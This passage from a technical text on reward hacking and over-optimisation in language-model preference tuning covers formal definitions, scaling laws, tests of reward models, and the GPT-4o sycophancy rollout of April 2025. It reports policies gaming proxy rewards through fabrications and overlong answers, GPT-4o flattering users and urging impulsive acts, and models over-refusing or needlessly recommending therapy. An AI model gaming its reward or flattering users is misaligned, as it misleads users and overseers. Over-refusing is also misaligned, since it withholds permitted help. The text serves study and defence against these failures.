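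| N | KL divergence | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.6 | −1.7 |

A set of 100 candidates includes a fabrication 1% of the time, and a set of 10,000 does so 63% of the time. The fabrication almost always gets the highest score in its set. As the sets get larger, the top score keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then collapses, which researchers call over-optimisation. A test on 1,000 held-out pairs would probably miss the problem, because there is an 82% chance that none of the pairs contains a fabrication.

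### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers also speak of reward hacking when a policy does well on a learned or hand-written reward, the proxy, and badly on the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

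$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy is an improvement according to one function and a deterioration according to the other.

In one example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

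Unlike the robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't, a language model can give each response any probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that with this freedom, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and the useless case where either the proxy or the true reward rates all policies equally.

Even if a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, a change in policy that raises the average score can lower the average true reward. For example, three responses might have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and scores of 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle response has an average true reward of 0.6 and an average score of 0.4. A policy that picks the best or the worst response with equal probability averages 0.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the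 average score by 0.1 and lowers the average true reward by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every disagreement between the two reward functions, including harmless cases where the proxy rates an excellent policy poorly, such as when a robot learning to wash dishes overlooks a way to solve climate change. Optimising a hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

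The definition is more useful when applied to a narrower set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The learned and true rewards are then a hackable pair only if one of these policies has a higher learned reward but a lower true reward than the other.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also use the reference policy as the standard. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the exact opposite of the true reward, because a bad result from optimising one of these is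 not a case of a good measure going wrong.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two go together in ordinary traffic. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but prevented the cars waiting to join from ever reaching their destinations.

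They found the same pattern in a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy's average true reward was 16.37. After reinforcement learning on the proxy with no penalty for moving away, it was 9.16. (The large model is a stand-in for the truth too. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it for comparison because they found that strong enough optimisation could hack it as well.)

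### How far a correlation can be trusted

A reward model that does well on held-out samples from the reference policy will normally meet the correlation condition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much protection this gives. Rescale the score $\hat s$ and the true reward $s$ so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation there. For any policy $\pi$ that writes only responses the reference policy could write,

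$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat s] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved. To see where the bound comes from, split the score into a part that follows the true reward and an error $z$ that is uncorrelated with it:

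$$\hat s = \rho\,s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z$$

The error averages zero under the reference policy, but its average can reach $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ under another policy. This worst case occurs when the policy has moved exactly towards the responses with the largest errors. Subtracting $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the score therefore gives a lower bound on the true reward.

In the example with fabrications, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.995. For best-of-100 sampling, $\chi^2$ is about 49, and the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 1.8, compared with the actual 2.4. For best-of-10,000, $\chi^2$ is about 4,700, and the bound falls to −2.3, not far below the actual −1.7. So even a near-perfect correlation guarantees nothing useful once the policy has moved far enough. The KL divergence is a poor indicator of this problem. It rises only from 3.6 to 8.2, because it grows with the logarithm of how much more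 probable a response has become, whereas $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself.

The correlation is also compatible with many different true rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) therefore train a policy to do well under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation, instead of relying on a single proxy.

### The curves of 2022

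These results show that a decline is possible, but not when it starts or how steep it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

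Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. In both formulas $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how soon it gives way to decline. Setting the derivative to zero locates the peak:

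| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at | $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Whole gain lost at | 4 times the peak's KL divergence | about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning has less support. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

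Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher one.

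Random errors in the scores cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose that each score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given score, the expected true reward then rises with the score at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real, so selection never does harm. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the training comparisons, where the relation between score and quality changes. They had seen optimised models, for instance, write very long answers when a short one would have been better. The fabrications in the first example are an extreme case, because their errors are large and occur where the score is highest.

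The gold model is also the main weakness of the design. It is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Because its scores are treated as the truth, the experiment also leaves out any difference between annotators' verdicts and what they actually want.

### The same peak without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of the KL penalty. SLiC is a variant that stops pushing a pair apart once the preferred response is ahead by a fixed margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in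 the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Most runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data, so the decline can begin before the model has trained on most of the comparisons. IPO was less affected than the other two, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning to these win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm the hump but are not enough to tell which of the two formulas describes it.

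The win rate also followed the same hump when plotted against how far the probability of the preferred responses had fallen. Models whose preferred responses had become less probable wrote better summaries up to a point, and worse ones beyond it. This supports the view that moderate likelihood displacement is harmless and that the damage depends on where the probability goes. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that the comparison did not include.

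### How the data limit the useful distance

Neither set of curves explains how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

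$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If the model is allowed to move only a short way, $K$ is smaller than $\log M$ and more data will not help. Once it is allowed to move far enough that $\log M$ is smaller, moving further will not help.

They derive this from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and the reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer picks $M$ pairs without knowing any rewards and learns which response in each pair is better. The reference policy also knows nothing about rewards, so its average is $\mu$. For any policy that uses the comparisons, the gain $\Delta$ over this average satisfies

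$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice. The bound from $K$ uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under that second one. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Because the reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and therefore

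$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The bound from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them yields $\mu$ on average. At best, then, the policy finds the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most $2pM$ compared responses suit the prompt, and the highest of $m$ normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. This maximum grows very slowly, from about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for a thousand draws to about 4.9 for a million.

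Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the upper bound. The developer takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, for large $M$ the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the bound. The argument also holds for noisy verdicts that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case the developer ranks responses by their share of wins, and with enough responses the errors in this ranking barely reduce the gain.

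The result suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. Doubling the number of comparisons then raises the budget by only about 0.7, because $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

The law describes the best result that any method could achieve, which levels off as $K$ grows and never falls. A larger budget would not harm a policy that maximised the most accurate reward estimate the data allow. The measured curves decline because of errors in actual reward models.

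The theory also leaves out how neural networks generalise. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar responses that nobody compared, whereas a real reward model applies what it learns from one response to others. The probability $p$ allows for this only crudely, by letting the same response suit many prompts. The bound also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so it does not apply to comparisons of the tuned model's own outputs collected during tuning.

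### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by repeating the gold-reward design with current models. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward labelled the comparisons, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, and each prompt's responses were split into 300 pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000.

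For the evaluation, the same model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-N sampling with each proxy for many values of N up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any N. They did this for ten training set sizes and fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the ten peaks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each curve accounts for. "Tilting" reweights the 8,192 responses to imitate the ideal RLHF policy, instead of using best-of-N sampling.

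| Proxy, verdicts and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. The two fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy verdicts. With exact verdicts, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better for the two larger proxies, by a small but statistically significant margin.

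Either way, returns diminish quickly. The largest training set is 500 times the size of the smallest. If the gain were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this would multiply it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{6.40}} \approx 1.4$$

If it were proportional to $\log M$, the factor would be about 2.0. Under the first rule, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take $600^4$ comparisons, or about 130 billion. The fitted curves include a free constant $a$, so the measured gains may not have grown by exactly these factors. The experiment supports the shape of the curve, while the factor of 1.4 is the theoretical prediction when $p$ is ignored.

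The good fit does not establish that the theory's mechanism is right. The gold rewards were not normally distributed, and in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, they were skewed towards low values. No test prompt appeared in training, so the proxies must have been generalising from shared features, which the theory hardly represents. The researchers also enlarged the training set by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs. The improvement may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons, and 300,000 comparisons on two prompts might have helped far less. They say that human preferences and actual policy training still need to be studied.

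### Accuracy that rises while quality falls

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide for a developer who wants to stop a DPO run at the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relation for IPO, but it disappeared when they compared only models of the same size. Held-out performance was of some use for choosing between reward models in the gold-reward experiments, where Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

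Most recently, in DPO runs by He and colleagues, held-out accuracy kept rising after the win rate had peaked. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, and the starting model had already learned to imitate that dataset's preferred responses.

He and colleagues attribute this to the model moving away from the dataset. Accuracy still measures how well the model ranks the dataset's responses, which other models wrote, while the win rate depends on the new responses it writes itself.

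Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2, which supplied the verdicts for the win rate, may have different preferences from the people who supplied those for the accuracy measurement. A model that learns the annotators' preferences more exactly could then win less often, even with no failure on unfamiliar responses. The summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues have the same ambiguity, because GPT-4 was the judge. The gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues avoid it by using one model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results, and they still found a peak and a decline. That makes the first explanation more plausible for DPO too, although their experiments did not include DPO.

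Accuracy can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the model's writing. He and colleagues trained models on a reward model's scores of their own outputs, using several methods including PPO, GRPO and an online form of DPO. At a high KL divergence, the implicit rewards of these models ranked fewer than half of the held-out human comparisons correctly. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were exploiting the reward model. But these methods never train on the responses in the dataset, so a model's probabilities for those responses may drift without affecting what it writes. The best runs of the same methods still beat the starting model on 81% to 85% of prompts, though the paper does not report whether these runs were among those with accuracy below one half.

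The RLHF run, which used GRPO, showed no decline in win rate over the range that He and colleagues tested. This doesn't show that RLHF avoids a decline, because the win rate may not have peaked yet, and the experiments with gold rewards show that reinforcement learning does have a peak. He and colleagues also point out that errors in a reward model can limit the gain without causing a decline, which may have happened here. In their main comparison on the same dataset, averaged over three runs, GRPO reached a win rate of 81.6%, slightly below DPO's 84.3%.

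Results from a single dataset also cannot establish where the peak lies for other data. HH-RLHF consists of short dialogues with older and weaker models, so a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 soon writes responses unlike those the annotators compared. If they had compared the tuned model's own responses, optimisation might have gone further before the model's accuracy and win rate diverged.

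## How to tell whether a gain will carry over

A developer usually has to judge a tuned model before knowing how it will do on the wider distribution of comparisons. The available tests range from a quick accuracy check to a trial with real users. In general, a test is stronger when it changes more of what training held constant, such as the prompts, the wording, the model that wrote the responses or the people who judge them.

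### A random held-out split

The easiest test is to set some comparisons aside at random before training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. This detects overfitting but not shortcuts such as favouring longer answers, because if longer answers usually win in the training pairs, they usually win in the held-out pairs too.

A small held-out set may not even detect overfitting. On 500 independent comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of

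$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

so the true figure could be anywhere between 66% and 74%. If 50 of the comparisons concern medicine, the margin for those is about 13 points, and a fall from 70% to 60% on medical questions could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 comparisons in every subgroup.

Testing two models on the same pairs is more precise than testing them on different pairs, because only the pairs they judge differently affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a new reward model corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes on 500 pairs and makes 20 new ones. It is 2 points more accurate, but the margin of error for that difference is 2.8 points.

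These margins assume that the comparisons are independent, which they rarely are. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. If 20 people judge 25 pairs each, and a model's successes on pairs judged by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 24 \times 0.05}$, or about 1.5, to 6 points.

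### Splitting by prompt, topic or annotator

A random split can put nearly the same prompt in both the training and test sets, which gives the fine-tuned model an advantage on the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 197,217 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On average, about a fifth of a month's prompts were duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Keeping all comparisons on similar prompts in the same set removes this advantage.

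Holding out a whole topic is a harder test, as in the experiments where training used engineering questions and testing used cooking questions. Splitting the data by date can also be a hard test, because prompts change over time. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

Leaving out all the verdicts of some annotators tests whether a model has learned more than the tastes of the annotators it was trained on. Tastes can differ a lot. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. But if 20 people supplied most of the data, leaving out four of them tests the model on only four new people's tastes.

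None of these splits exposes a shortcut that works for every topic and annotator. A developer who suspects such a shortcut can divide the test pairs by it. Suppose the better response is longer in 80% of pairs and a reward model is 70% accurate overall. The model could be 80% accurate when the better response is longer but only 30% accurate when it is shorter. A test set of 500 pairs would contain 100 in which the better response is shorter. The margin of error on those 100 would be about 9 points, small enough to detect a gap this large.

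### Rewording the responses

A developer can also reword the responses and check whether the ranking stays the same. A good paraphrase doesn't change which response in a pair is better, so the original judgement still applies. If the ranking changes, it depends on particular words, as Razin and colleagues found when they tested implicit rewards on a few fixed paraphrases.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the test harder by searching for a paraphrase that reverses the order. The method finds the words that most affect the score, has GPT-4o reword the response there, and repeats this until the reward model's ranking flips. In one example, a user says they feel much better when drunk. A reward model at first scored an answer that suggested deep breathing above one that expressed pleasure that the user enjoyed drinking, but the rewording reversed this. The reworded advice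 begins with "Wow", which makes it more flippant than the original. Another kind of edit added a warning to the better response and a note saying that the worse one was safe.

Such a search does not measure how often a reward model errs on ordinary text, because the researchers started from pairs the model had ranked correctly and studied the edits that reversed the order. But worst-case errors matter for tuning, which also searches for wordings with high scores.

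The researchers then looked for signs of these reversals inside the reward models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden representation as a much longer list of numbers. Most of these numbers are zero for any given text, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell reversed pairs from original ones, based on how much the two responses in a pair differed on each number. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, the classifier was 94.6% accurate on paraphrased HH-RLHF pairs. When given the hidden representations instead, it was 50.9% accurate, no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 85.3% with the autoencoder's numbers and 68.1% with the hidden representations.

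A detector like this could flag doubtful rankings without new human verdicts. However, it learned to separate original text from text that GPT-4o reworded, so it may partly be detecting GPT-4o's style. A useful control would be pairs that GPT-4o reworded without reversing the choice. Wrong choices were also harder to correct than to detect. For the same Skywork model, a correction learned from the autoencoder's features restored the right choice in 81.3% of HH-RLHF pairs with appended notes, but in 20.5% of paraphrased ones.

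### Pairs of equal quality

A paraphrase usually keeps the length and format of a response, so it reveals little about whether the reward model is biased towards either. To measure such a bias, a developer can use ties like those in tie training and check how much a feature changes the reward model's score. If bullet points alone raise the score by 0.8, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would choose the bulleted version 69% of the time.

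Prompts that naturally have several equally good answers can also serve as a test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 of them, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers. Suppose red, green and blue score 3.0, 2.6 and 1.2, and brown scores 0.9. The order is right, but the spread of 1.8 is larger than the gap of 0.3. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from blue to red than from brown to blue.

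The weakness of tests with equal pairs is that they cover only the differences that somebody thought to include.

### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

Developers often rely on public benchmarks instead of building their own tests. A benchmark has different prompts and responses from the training data, but the same shortcuts can work on it, for instance if similar models wrote the responses or people with similar habits chose the right answers.

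The full RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are real user requests that Malik and colleagues had not seen in earlier evaluations. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models Malik and colleagues had trained, which suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

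Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched RewardBench 2 for shortcuts. They had a language model propose surface patterns as short programs, such as a check for more than 300 words. They then ran each program on the responses and kept the patterns associated with correct or incorrect answers in two separate parts of the data. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the listed verdict with and without the pattern.

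| Domain | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Correct when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Incorrect | 6.4 | 18% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Incorrect | 6.1 | 19% |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Correct | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Correct | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Correct | 2.8 | 47% |
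| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Incorrect | 2.0 | 16% |

The Focus domain tests whether a reward model scores on-topic answers higher. Its long answers are correct 18% of the time, and the odds ratio implies that answers of 300 words or fewer are correct about 58% of the time. A reward model that simply scored long answers lower would therefore do well, while one with the usual bias towards length would do badly even if it could judge relevance. Malik and colleagues generated the incorrect answers from slightly altered prompts and the correct ones from the originals, which may have made their lengths differ.

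In the Safety domain, each prompt has one response that declines the request and three that comply. Declining is the right choice, so an apology is not really a spurious feature here. But any reward model that favours refusals will score well, including one trained on comparisons in which refusals always won. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model would prefer a helpful answer to a refusal when the request is harmless.

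None of the 95 candidate patterns was significant for precise instruction following, where a program checked whether each response obeyed a rule such as avoiding the letter "u". Simple shortcuts are therefore least likely to inflate a score in this domain. However, it has only 160 prompts, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns. A pattern in the data need not affect a model. Their main experiments used classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and neither of the two models tested met their criterion for relying on the pattern with the highest odds ratio.

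### How well a benchmark score predicts the tuned model

Even a benchmark without shortcuts is useful only if reward models that score higher on it produce better policies. Malik and colleagues tested this with best-of-16 sampling, using each of 113 reward models to choose among a Tülu 3 model's responses on seven sets of tasks. The quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. However, the reward models ranged widely in quality, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a range than among a few good candidates.

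The relationship between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the trained model's performance was much weaker when the same Tülu model was trained with PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought it to about the level of Tülu's DPO model, which averaged 60.3. Some reward models with even higher scores, which came from a different starting model than the Tülu model did, such as Llama's own instruction-tuned version, often failed to improve it at all. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO.

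The contrast is probably due in part to how far each method moves from the untuned model. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the untuned model, and it chooses among responses that model wrote. PPO can move the policy towards responses unlike those in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model, instead of using that reward model itself.

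*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores generally correlate with reward model quality, but that a higher score does not always lead to a better policy. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size raised its scores on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, mainly by making its answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and the policy scored best after correction for style.

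*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on benchmarks of individual users' preferences with how the policies they produce rank. Its own benchmark had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two alternative benchmarks stayed below 0.15. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models. If so, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

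### A second reward model as judge

To find out what happens during tuning, a developer has to test the policy's new responses, but nobody has judged them. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tried to solve this problem by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. They then ran RLHF against the first, called the train model, and used the second, the test model, to score the policy as training went on.

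The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, then began to diverge, with the train model scoring the policy higher on average than the test model did. The researchers repeated this with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were more robust to optimisation.

The divergence detects some errors and misses others. Write each model's score as the true reward plus an error $s$ that both share and an error $e$ of its own:

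$$\hat r_{\text{train}} = r + s + e_{\text{train}}, \qquad \hat r_{\text{test}} = r + s + e_{\text{test}}$$

When we subtract one score from the other, $r$ and $s$ cancel, so the gap measures how far the policy has exploited quirks found in only one half of the data. If both halves favour long answers, the policy's answers can keep getting longer without any gap appearing. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that correlated failures made their experiments inconclusive.

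*Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a similar test with best-of-N sampling. On HH-RLHF, a gap between the two reward models appeared only at high N, but on SHP, the dataset based on Reddit votes, it was already clear at an N of about four. A small gap on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. The test would be stronger if the second reward model also came from a different pretraining run, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same run share more of their errors.

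Bai and colleagues also compared the policy's scores with the scores of the responses in the comparisons, a check that needs no second model. The policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores reached the extreme upper end, where the data contain few examples. Earlier in the project, their policies had often recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

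### New judgements of the tuned model's outputs

The most direct test is to have people compare the tuned model's responses with those of an earlier version. Bai and colleagues did this at several points during training. Their models improved a great deal, but the crowdworkers' choices did not match the gains the reward model predicted. A significant part of the mismatch arose because the models had begun to give a different kind of response.

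New comparisons also show how well a reward model handles better responses. Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on comparisons of responses from all their models. It ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from their initial models, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked the best of several samples, and 67% when the responses came from models tuned with RLHF. Some of this decline is expected, because good responses are harder to tell apart.

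Measuring a win rate precisely takes many judgements. With 500 comparisons, a win rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons. The result also depends on who judges and by what standard, and collecting more judgements from the same people does not correct a bias they share.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update of April 2025 with users before releasing it, and the results were good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings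 had probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' response.

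The rollout began on 24 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The A/B test was in many ways the strongest kind of test because it used real users, their own prompts and the tuned model's own responses. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattering answers higher, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o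 / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A narrower test might have found the sycophancy with little effort. For example, OpenAI could have asked the model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and checked whether the answer changed to match. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

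### Training on Chatbot Arena data

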